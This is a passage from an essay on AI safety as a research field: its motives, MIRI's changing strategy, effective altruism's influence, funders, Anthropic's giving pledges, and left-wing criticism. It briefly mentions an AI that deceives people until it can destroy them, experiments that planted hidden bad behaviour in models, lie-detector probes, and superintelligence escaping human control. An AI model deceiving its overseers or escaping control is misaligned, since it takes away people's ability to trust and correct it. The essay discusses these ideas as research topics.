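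Much of the technical research has not taken up these distinctions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. This is less surprising given that the researchers searched for papers citing four well-known studies, all about training models with human feedback, largely in the form of preferences. A search that began with philosophy journals would have found more definitions. Still, companies have used these human feedback methods to build their products.

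Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, reject the idea that people would share one goal if only they understood each other. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* argues that societies hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts, including a shared sense of what behaviour is appropriate in a given place. Violence that suits a fantasy game, for example, would be wrong in a kindergarten. The researchers also think that older worries about machines missing the obvious are out of date. In 2016, researchers wondered how to make a cleaning robot throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, a distinction that language models can already make.

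This is a better account of how a chatbot should talk to strangers than of what it should do for Maya. She breaks no social rule by studying or by watching television, so the assistant can't use appropriateness to decide which to encourage. And if her neighbours disapproved of women studying, an assistant that followed local norms would discourage her. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that shared norms can keep bad behaviour going.

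AI companies have to train their models before anyone settles these questions, and some employ philosophers to help. Amanda Askell, who trained as a philosopher, was lead author on an influential 2021 Anthropic paper proposing that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Those aims conflict when an honest answer would hurt somebody, so the work includes deciding what a model should do in such cases. Carlsmith, who wrote the report on power-seeking AI, is also a philosopher and has since joined Anthropic. Askell has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, but we can't infer from that why she chose her research.

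### What a network represents

In a 2018 post, MIRI asks what it takes for a system to contain a small representation of the real world. A hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest seems to have one, even though much of it is wrong, while a program's internal chessboard doesn't seem to be one, even though it is accurate in every detail. MIRI offers no answer and suspects that the question is confused.

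Philosophers have discussed a similar case, in which a frog snaps at both flies and small black pellets. Its brain may represent flies and sometimes make mistakes, or it may represent small dark moving things and be right every time.

The same doubt affects tools for checking AI systems. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in a chatbot that appears whenever it writes something false, and they use the pattern as a lie detector. The pattern might represent "this is false" or "most people would reject this". Tests on well-known facts can't distinguish the two, because most people would reject the false statements. But if the pattern represents what most people would reject, the detector could fail when the chatbot repeats a falsehood that most people believe. The researchers can strengthen the pattern artificially and see whether the answers change. A change would show that the network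 uses the pattern, but not which meaning it has.

Paul Christiano, a former leader of OpenAI's alignment work, posed a question that shows how a worry about safety can become pure mathematics. It concerns a randomly built network with 20 yes-or-no inputs and 10 outputs, each equally likely to be positive or negative. For any one combination of inputs, the chance that all ten outputs are negative is 1 in 1,024. There are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or about a million, so about 1,024 of them should make every output negative.

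Suppose a network never gives the all-negative result for any input. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were no reason for this. Christiano conjectures that there is always a piece of evidence, short enough to check quickly, that would show with about 99 per cent confidence that we have such a network and not a random one. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he gave in October 2025, Aaronson suggests thinking of the all-negative result as an AI killing everyone. He is sceptical of the conjecture because he suspects that a network could avoid that result for reasons nobody could ever work out, in which case a system might be safe without anyone being able to show it.

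Aaronson likes the question because it has an answer. He and his student John Dunbar have worked out for which kinds of network it makes sense to ask it, but they have not settled it.

### Orthodox and Reform

Researchers drawn by curiosity disagree about strategy as much as others do. In his November 2022 blog post *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson described two camps using names borrowed from Judaism. The "Orthodox" branch, which he identified with Yudkowsky and MIRI, mainly fears an AI with goals of its own that deceives people until it is strong enough to destroy them. Its members see little to learn from today's systems and little point in explaining the danger to the public. The "Reform" branch, in which he included himself, worries at least as much about people using AI as a weapon. It expects trouble to build up slowly and considers public support close to a moral requirement. It also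 studies existing systems to find out which ideas don't work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered in the comments that four of Aaronson's eight contrasts were lopsided but basically right and the other four were unfair. He agreed that the Orthodox get little feedback from reality and said this was one reason for their pessimism. But he asked how studying an image generator's mistakes would show anyone how to align an AI that might be deceiving them. He also guessed that people would be able to destroy the world with AI only about a year before AI could do it alone, and he put the chance that they would do so in that year at 5 per cent. *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment*, a reply on LessWrong, objected that the labels would only encourage tribal conflict.

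Kokotajlo's question was a good one in 2022, but experiments have since come closer to answering it. Hubinger's team hid bad behaviour in models and then tried to train it out. They learned something about deception in existing systems, though they had created the deception themselves.

The two branches don't correspond to two motives, since MIRI's staff shared Aaronson's interest in fundamental questions and he placed them in the branch opposite his own. The branches have also changed since he described them. By 2024, MIRI had made public communication one of its main activities.

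### MIRI and the removal of confusion

In its 2018 post by Soares and other staff, MIRI called the aim of its research "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares gives the example of infinity. A ten-year-old may ask how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if we subtract infinity from both sides. These questions would have confused the best mathematicians of 1700 just as much. A twenty-year-old student today can answer them, although she is no cleverer than those mathematicians, because she has learned the better concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out.

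Soares argued that AI needs the same kind of work. If researchers build something much more capable than a person, they will have to aim it precisely, and he thought that nobody, including him, could yet say exactly what "aiming" means. But people can build such a system without understanding it. Evolution favoured genes that spread, and it produced humans who enjoy ice cream and use contraception. A training process could likewise produce a capable system with goals that its designers never intended. Researchers therefore need the theory before they build the system, and MIRI thought they had little time left.

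This is an argument from importance, but MIRI was open about its other reasons. Soares wrote that most of his colleagues wanted to improve humanity's chances of survival and probably also had "a taste" for understanding the foundations of the universe. Many had studied fundamental physics. He offered recruits "good, old-fashioned fun", and warned that the position was a terrible deal for anyone who just wanted a job.

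MIRI also decided to keep most of its new results secret, partly because it couldn't tell in advance whether they would help only with safety or also help people build more capable AI. Interval arithmetic, for example, tracks the largest error a calculation could contain, but it doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory was invented long before computers and later helped people develop machine learning. MIRI also reported that researchers thought more freely in closed rooms, where they didn't have to consider the consequences of every idea in advance.

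MIRI's policy of secrecy had a serious drawback, which MIRI partly acknowledged. It expected outsiders to think its work had no practical interest, and it said the evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments. Work like that depends more than most on critics who can find the flaws, and secrecy kept most of those critics from seeing it.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He meant the newer, software-heavy projects. The secrecy designed to protect them also kept outsiders from examining what had gone wrong. The smaller agent foundations team carried on. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. In a late 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers had estimated when AGI would arrive,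 and the median was nine years away. The public and politicians had also responded to warnings better than MIRI expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that MIRI now saw more hope in an agreement between governments to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results soon enough. One reader asked why MIRI would drop research that could use the time a halt is meant to gain. A MIRI staff member replied that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though he was glad the work existed. A footnote in the January update gives another answer. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should first find ways to make humans more intelligent and then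 leave alignment to those humans.

Some at MIRI disagreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart wrote in the same update that research would be the institute's main strength in the longer run. She wanted more experiments, and theory that could help regulators write safety standards. Garrabrant and others on the team planned to continue as independent researchers. Demski had been out of work for a little over a month when he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, in August, that he had no funding yet. He had decided, for his own "sanity & happiness", to mostly stop worrying about it and get back to "thinking about the most important things". His phrase reflects both kinds of reason, since he enjoys the questions and believes they matter.

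### Choosing a problem and leaving it

After years of working on the same questions, MIRI's leaders and Demski disagreed about what to do next. The former doctor would recognise the leaders' reasoning. She chose her field on the basis of a calculation, and the same calculation would give her reason to try something else if she came to believe that her research could not finish in time.

When Aaronson decided whether to join OpenAI, he cared a great deal about whether he could make progress, which is close to what effective altruists call tractability and personal fit. He also looked for work that hundreds of capable engineers at OpenAI couldn't do better than him, as a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours might have told him to do. But he ignored the scale of the problem, so he might still have chosen one whose solution could save nobody.

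They also judge success differently. The doctor wants to know how much the risk has fallen, but nobody can measure that, so she relies on substitutes, such as whether a company adopts her method. The mathematician can often check whether a proof is correct. In slides for a 2023 talk, also called *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson wrote that science generally needs either data or a clear mathematical theory, so that something outside the researcher can show him when he is wrong. His standard is easier to apply than the doctor's, but it only tests whether a result is true. Deconfusion is harder to check by either standard, because people can feel less confused without being right.

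Short timelines affect the two researchers differently. If the doctor expects AGI in three years, she will drop a ten-year project. The mathematician may carry on, because three years of work on an interesting question are still worthwhile. Aaronson told AXRP that AI moved so much faster than quantum computing that going back to quantum computing would almost be a relief. He also said that once a question interests him, it never fully leaves him while it remains open. A researcher with this kind of attachment is harder to discourage than the doctor, but also harder to redirect if the question turns out not to matter.

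### Is curiosity a good guide?

Curiosity isn't a reliable guide to which questions matter, since it drew Isaac Newton to alchemy for years as well as to gravity. Curious people may also find it easy to believe that their favourite question is important. Christiano has tried to formalise heuristic arguments, which make a mathematical claim likely without proving it, and he thinks this would help people understand what AI systems are doing. Aaronson called the problem an "awesome question" that he would love to think about in any case. But he added that the connection with alignment had always been much stronger in Christiano's mind than in his own, and that a solution might also help people build more powerful AI. Aaronson had less reason than Christiano to exaggerate the connection, because he would have enjoyed the question without it.

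The record of the past few years also favours people who study real systems. Aaronson said in October 2025 that progress in alignment had been "almost entirely empirical". After more than three years in the field, he still had no systematic answer to what theorists like him could contribute, only a collection of problems where theory had helped or plausibly could. But he explained why people might need theory later. Researchers can't yet prove much about what a model will do in situations unlike any in its training, and methods found by trial and error may stop working on systems far more capable than the ones they were tested on.

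A commenter on MIRI's January 2024 update disagreed, arguing that the institute had given up too soon. The commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. The commenter gave the example of late nineteenth-century physicists, who were sure that something in the universe must be at absolute rest. They spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until Einstein dropped the assumption. The commenter also cited Newton and Darwin as evidence that conceptual progress can come suddenly.

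These examples show that a breakthrough is possible, but not that one is likely within nine years. Darwin worked on his theory for about twenty years before publishing it. The examples also involve some of the most successful scientists in history, and a fair sample would include people whose strange ideas led nowhere. Even Einstein spent much of his later life looking for a unified theory of physics that he never found.

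MIRI's own history is better evidence that nobody knows how to rank research directions. The institute set out to speed up AI in 2000, turned to alignment in 2003, prioritized community building from about 2006, agent foundations from 2013 and software from 2017, and moved to policy in 2023. Each time, intelligent people who cared about the result decided something else was more useful. Somebody who let MIRI's ranking decide her career in 2013 would have had to retrain twice, though MIRI may have been right to change as the facts changed.

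If rankings are this unreliable, researchers may do better by spreading out. Suppose there are ten possible approaches, only one of which would work, and ten researchers. If they all follow the same ranking, and it is no better than a guess, the chance that anyone tries the right approach is 10 per cent. If each of them follows an interest that has nothing to do with the others', the chance is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

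A funder who assigned one researcher to each approach would raise the figure to 100 per cent, so the example supports variety more than curiosity. It also assumes that the researchers are curious about different things. In 2018 MIRI said that it had until recently required new researchers to match its taste very closely. Ten people who all love logic and fundamental physics may choose the same two or three approaches, in which case choosing by curiosity is no better than choosing by a ranking.

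Curiosity may be more useful for keeping people working on a problem than for helping them choose one. When an organisation that had judged Demski's research by its likely results stopped paying for it, he carried on without a salary. This will have been valuable if agent foundations turns out to matter, but otherwise curiosity will have kept a capable person on the wrong problem. A few cases like his can't show which happens more often, and the cases we hear about in other sciences are mostly successes.

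A funder can make use of researchers' curiosity without relying on it to choose what matters. The funder must first decide whether work driven by curiosity belongs to the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple definition, that a research project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. If a project's aim is whatever its researcher hopes to achieve, the mathematician's work would not qualify, even if it were identical to the doctor's. It makes more sense to look at what the project is for, which its funders may have decided.

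Some donors decide by calculation to fund this research. PIBBSS runs fellowships that bring researchers from fields such as biology and philosophy into AI safety. A donor who gave it $25,000 explained in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that some of the "blue sky" research it supports has a low chance of paying off, but might be critical if easier approaches fail or if AGI takes longer than expected. Aaronson's group in Texas has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, the successor to Open Philanthropy, to look for uses of theoretical computer science in alignment. Donors need to believe that the research might reduce the danger from AI, but researchers can work on it just because the problem interests them.

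## Who does the work, who pays, and what difference motives make

How far AI safety is an effective altruist field depends on whom we count. McAleese counted about 1,100 people, but only at organisations that describe their work as AI safety. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched the proceedings of twelve conferences since 2020 and found 9,634 authors whose relevant papers were all about safety. Most had written only one such paper. Effective altruists could be a majority of the first group and a small minority of the second.

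### Counting effective altruists

Koehler (2025) argued in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* that AI safety still needs effective altruists. She directs the 80,000 Hours website, so she has an interest in the answer. In the discussion that followed, Ben West, who is also in the movement, guessed that effective altruists usually make up less than a quarter of the trust and safety teams at leading AI companies, but more than 80 per cent of the people on the "scrappiest/least glamorous" safety projects he had worked on.

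Another commenter thought that nearly everyone doing the best work, including Nanda and Yudkowsky, had values typical of EA, whether or not they used the label. A third commenter replied that this was unsurprising, because if effective altruists decide which work is best and then steer people into it, most of the people doing it will share their values.

A survey could improve on these guesses, but the result would depend on where the organisers recruited. A notice on the EA Forum would attract too many effective altruists, while an email to conference authors would miss researchers who publish mainly on forums. Motives are also becoming harder to observe. When AI safety was obscure and badly paid, anyone who chose it probably cared about it. One reader of Koehler's draft remarked that it can now be harder to tell from AI work alone "how altruistically motivated someone is".

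In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the field's ideas form and spread. They looked at web forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions, and argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might learn about AI risk on a forum, get careers advice from people who write there, and win a prize that other members judge. If all these people share a mistaken assumption, the student may never meet anyone who questions it.

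This is a reasonable worry about any small field, and it is worse in one where researchers must rely on judgement because they can't run the decisive experiment. But members of the community disagree about much. Carlsmith's reviewers gave very different estimates of the risk, and MIRI's leaders gave up on research that some of their staff wanted to continue. The assumptions most likely to escape criticism are those that both sides of such disputes share, such as the assumption that AI could become far more capable than people.

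### Two separate literatures

Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety researchers work with people in AI ethics, which mainly studies discrimination, labour, surveillance, accountability and power in AI systems already in use. They began with 102,329 papers, kept those containing at least one of 216 keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 papers left, 44.6 per cent matched only safety keywords, 45.9 per cent only ethics keywords, and 9.5 per cent both.

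Roytburg and Miller then looked at who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people on the same side. The figure would have been about 50 per cent if authors who worked on only one of the two subjects had chosen partners from among themselves at random. A few people account for most of the contact between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one side rose to 89.7 per cent.

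The divide may be less complete than this suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had work that matched keywords from both lists, more than had stayed entirely in either field. A safety researcher who mentioned fairness once could be counted in this group, so the figure overstates how many people work on both subjects. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where safety researchers publish much of their work.

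Roytburg and Miller describe EA as a heavy influence on AI safety, but their network can't show that EA caused the separation between safety and ethics researchers. The two groups have different training, attend different conferences and often study different systems. Those differences could separate them without any ideological divide, just as heart specialists seldom write papers with kidney specialists. To find out whether motives matter, someone would have to compare researchers with similar training and different reasons for doing the work.

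### The funders

EA's influence on the funding is easier to see. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animals, AI safety and the EA community, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story from November 2026. A comparison in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, from March 2026, implies a total of about $4 billion. The larger figure may include money promised but not yet paid. Neither article gives the share that went to AI, which was 15 per cent in 2017.

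Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also funds AI safety research through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Governments now fund it too. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. AI companies pay the salaries of their own safety teams.

Nobody seems to have a reliable breakdown of who funds AI safety. But if Coefficient has directed $8 billion in about twelve years, it has averaged less than $700 million a year across all its causes. If 80,000 Hours' upper estimate of spending on alignment and control is right, most of that spending must come from other sources, unless Coefficient now spends far more than its average and gives most of it to AI. A large part presumably comes from AI companies, which fund safety work for commercial as well as moral reasons.

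New donors may not bring new opinions about what to fund. Coefficient invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to contribute to funds its staff manage. Transformer names Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as other advisers for large AI safety donors. If a hundred employees of an AI company follow the same adviser, a researcher the adviser turns down may have nobody else to ask for funding.

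Two funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz, also invested early in Anthropic. KSL reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. That removes a private reason to favour the company, although the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

### Anthropic's pledges

In January 2026 all seven of Anthropic's co-founders were pledging to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Dario Amodei argued, according to Fortune (2026), that AI could concentrate wealth enough to "break society", a concern someone can hold without comparing charities as effective altruists do.

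The value of the pledge has risen with Anthropic's. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its October estimate on the latest private share price. Anthropic then sold shares to the public at $83 each and began trading on 19 November, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put the pledge at $112 billion. The share price fell below $83 the following week but had reached $91.88 by 27 November, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026).

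| Date in 2026 | Basis | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| January | Forbes' estimate of $3.7 billion per founder | about $21 billion |
| March | Company valued at $380 billion | $37.8 billion |
| October | Latest private share price | nearly $80 billion |
| 18 November | $83 a share | $112 billion |
| 27 November | $91.88 a share | about $124 billion |

The January and 27 November values come from multiplying the reported figures. Both count shares, and Sloan reports in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* that the founders must keep most of theirs for up to a year, although each sold about $280 million of stock in the offering.

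The formal pledge is also narrower than early reports suggested, because it covers the founders' personal shares in Anthropic rather than all their wealth. The prospectus, the legal document for the share sale, calls the pledge "revocable and not legally binding", as quoted in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026). The pledge has no timetable, and a founder could fulfil it by moving shares into a private foundation that spends slowly.

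Anthropic's founders could give away most of their shares and still keep control. According to Sloan, a company that the founders own has 50.1 per cent of the votes at Anthropic, and keeps them as long as the founders hold at least 2 per cent of the ordinary voting shares they had when trading began. If they gave away 80 per cent of those shares, they would still have ten times the minimum.

Anthropic itself plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders agree, and it adds its own shares to employees' donations. It says these contributions and the founders' pledge will together direct about 20 per cent of its shares to the public good. At the offering's valuation of $1.5 trillion, that would be about $300 billion. TechCrunch estimated $156 billion, a figure that Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* repeats. The two figures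 must differ in what they count, the share price they use, or both.

### How many at Anthropic are effective altruists?

Some employees have also signed Giving What We Can's 10 per cent pledge. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 50 signatories. Infobae describes them as current and former employees, but the Greek site Madata, reporting the same analysis, says they include investors. The Financial Times found that more than 60 current and former employees had signed.

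Anthropic has 5,300 employees, so even if 60 signatories all still worked there, they would be only about 1 per cent of the staff, though according to Transformer, dozens or even hundreds more have probably signed. About half of the staff use the donation-matching scheme, which suggests that generosity at the company extends well beyond people who publicly follow EA.

Signatories are much more common among the founders. Three of the seven, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, have signed. According to Madata, The Economist valued three founders' pledges at about $6 billion, which is consistent with the offer price that valued each founder's shares at about $20 billion. But this estimate applies a pledge about income to shares, and the same founders have already promised eight times as much of their stock under the other pledge.

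Amodei has said that he is not part of EA, and Transformer reports that his sister Daniela, another founder, has also distanced herself from it. They still have close connections to the movement. Daniela is married to Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and now works at Anthropic. Transformer also calls Ben Mann a co-founder, although he isn't one of the seven who made the pledge. In 2019 he wrote a blog post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined.

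Amodei's signature on the Giving What We Can pledge is weaker evidence about his reasons for working on AI than it looks. He joined in 2010, as the 43rd member, when the pledge was only about fighting poverty in developing countries, and Giving What We Can broadened it to other causes in 2014. He once explained publicly why he had given $10,000 to VillageReach, which improves access to vaccines. Someone can hold such views about charity, work on AI for other reasons and decline to join a movement. But many of the company's early staff believed that developing AI safely was the most important thing they could do in their careers, which is much closer to EA's way of choosing a cause.

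### Choosing problems and employers

Koehler gives two reasons to think EA motives improve the work. Effective altruists keep asking what would do the most good, so they should change direction more readily when the facts change. They also belong to a moral community that can reward them for turning down money and status. She thinks both will matter more if AI raises questions that common sense can't settle, such as whether digital minds should have rights.

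The best evidence that motives affect the choice of problem comes from people who explain why they changed course, as Nanda and MIRI's leaders did. Donors can change course for similar reasons. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats, argued that if Anthropic's employees will soon give large sums to the causes he supports, his own donations will do more good if he makes them before then. He said he would probably plan his giving accordingly.

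West's estimate that effective altruists make up over 80 per cent of the people working on the least glamorous projects fits Koehler's theory, since people who care about status would avoid these jobs. But funding could also explain it. EA donors pay for many small projects, which hire through personal contacts. If a government paid for the same projects and advertised the jobs widely, the share of effective altruists might fall sharply even if nobody's motives changed.

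Motive and funding can also have separate effects. Donors can direct the work of someone who doesn't share their reasons, as Coefficient does with its grant to Aaronson's group, and a researcher like Demski can keep working for a while without pay. We can't tell from these two cases which effect is larger across the field.

Motives are a poor guide to where people choose to work. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) names two safety researchers who signed the 10 per cent pledge, Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon. Hubinger works at Anthropic, but Coxon left, warning that superintelligence could escape human control. Two people who want to do as much good as possible can disagree about whether a company makes the world safer, and that may decide where they work.

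Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. She thinks the effective altruism movement's influence now works against its ideals. In reply to Koehler, she called effective altruist AI safety "a talent program for Anthropic". She argued that young members fear seeming unsophisticated if they criticise the company, and that teaching more people EA would not make them more flexible. West replied that he too was often annoyed by colleagues who preferred the pay and comfort of big AI companies, but that effective altruists still did a disproportionate share of the unglamorous work. Both claims can be true, because a movement can send many people to Anthropic and also supply most of the staff for tiny projects.

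### Openness

Researchers may keep their results secret because they fear helping the wrong people, as researchers at MIRI did. An AI company may also withhold results to protect a product. Outsiders can't check the work in either case.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, published in July, Navaie (2026) proposes that outsiders should be able to check safety claims before anyone relies on them. The paper sets out eight principles, with levels of disclosure for results that are dangerous or commercially sensitive. Its central argument is that ordinary AI researchers can celebrate a system that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, while safety researchers have to worry about the other 0.1 per cent.

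In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed the limits of their findings, but only one met his standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or another team's attempt to break its main claim. With such a small sample, the true share of papers with independent checks could still be as high as

3.84 / (10 + 3.84) ≈ 28%

at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Navaie coded all ten papers himself, and he plans a larger study with a second coder. The pilot also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether alignment researchers check one another less than other scientists do, or whether effective altruists behave differently from their colleagues.

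His proposal doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A result can be sound or mistaken whether the researcher is sincere or joined for the salary. If another team repeats the experiment, readers have less need to know why the first team did it.

### Willingness to slow down

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and concern about AI risk is a plausible explanation. But the letter asked only for preparations, so signing it is weak evidence of what the signatories would do if slowing down made their own company lose its lead.

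The pledges could make that decision harder even for a generous founder. If a delay lowered Anthropic's share price by 10 per cent, the founders' pledged donations would fall by about $12 billion, enough to save 3 million lives if charities could keep saving them for $4,000 each. A founder who planned to keep his promise would therefore have an altruistic reason to avoid the delay as well as a selfish one. But 3 million is about 0.04 per cent of the people alive today, so a delay that lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points would be expected to save more lives than the lost donations. Someone who trusts such estimates should accept that delay, but a founder would see the share price fall without being able to see whether the risk had fallen too.

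Money from Anthropic could also affect people who own no shares in the company. Its safety policy, which Karnofsky helped to rewrite, recommends that independent bodies review companies' safety claims and requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has pointed out that the company's employees could become major donors to nonprofits that might do these reviews. A reviewer who depends on those donations may be reluctant to publish a damaging report, even if she and the donors sincerely want AI to be safe.

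This effect is plausible but has not yet been documented. Some effective altruists predict that donors from the industry will avoid groups that threaten it, and Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient, thinks PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to receive much. Donors might also sincerely doubt that those groups' plans would work. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and their first large donations will be better evidence than anyone has now.

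## Critics on the left

Many people on the left distrust AI safety because billionaires pay for much of it and AI companies employ many of the people who do it. Critics often combine five arguments: that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now, that EA money helped start the race between AI companies, that the movement's ideas descend from eugenics, that its method overlooks justice, and that it lets a small group decide which risks count. These claims need different evidence, and someone can accept one without the others. For example, a trade unionist may think that effective altruists neglect justice and still fear that companies will lose control of AI.

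### Distraction

American hospitals have used an algorithm that referred Black patients for extra care less often than equally ill white patients. A legislator with time for only one AI bill has to choose between addressing this kind of discrimination and addressing superintelligence. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) adds that the editors also complained that talk of doom encourages countries to race and lets technology executives dominate the debate.

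Some people in AI safety have invited the charge. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva and Oduro, *Whose Safety?*, 2026).

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether ordinary readers lose interest in AI's present harms when they read about catastrophe. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing.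 The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would vary between the groups that read them.

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. One result in the second experiment favoured the critics. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. People in that experiment thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had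 read.

This is good evidence about readers, at least in the minutes after they read five headlines, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can rate both dangers eight out of ten, whereas a foundation with $10 million can't give all of it to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, similarly accepts that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, political agendas and regulators' attention.

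Swoboda and colleagues found little sign of distraction in lawmaking. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Risto Uuk, one of the researchers, works for Tegmark's institute, but readers can check these examples. The examples are also dated, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and Newsom signed a law on frontier AI that September. Silva and Oduro cite that law and a similar one in New York as a sign that politicians' attention has shifted. But neither law shows that legislators would otherwise have passed one about discrimination.

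Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at roughly 5 to 7 per cent, so ethics research did not shrink as safety research grew. But ethics might have grown faster if safety had not attracted so many students and so much money.

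Settling the question would require tracking particular budgets. A researcher could compare foundations that took up AI safety after 2023 with similar foundations that didn't, and see whether the first group cut its grants for civil rights and labour. Without that evidence, the argument remains plausible for institutions but looks weak for the public.

### Money and the race

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies discrimination in AI, lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In a Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) wrote that the movement was driving AI research and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety.

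The history gives her some support. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined its board. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's companies put about $500 million into Anthropic. Both AI companies recruited people who wanted the technology to be safe, and both now compete to build the most capable models. Without the promise of safety, some of their early staff might have stayed in universities.

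Defenders can answer that the race had bigger causes. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, was $1 billion, more than thirty times Open Philanthropy's grant. Google had already bought DeepMind, and Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Several Chinese companies with no ties to EA have built strong models. But early money can have a disproportionate effect, because it helps a new organisation hire people and gives it a reputation for caution.

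When Open Philanthropy made the grant to OpenAI, it said it expected most of the benefit to come from working closely with OpenAI rather than from the money. The influence did not last. OpenAI's board, which included two people with ties to EA, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within a week.

The dispute is about how much later the race would have begun without effective altruists. This can't be tested directly, but former employees could say where they would otherwise have worked, and Google's records could show how long it would have held back its own chatbot if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. People inside the movement make the same complaint, so loyalty to one side is a poor guide to the answer. Holly Elmore's charge that EA supplies Anthropic with talent, for example, is close to Gebru's.

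If Gebru is right, effective altruists made a serious mistake by accidentally helping to create the danger they want to reduce. The danger would be no less real, and they would still have reason to work on it, although other people may reasonably want somebody else in charge.

### TESCREAL

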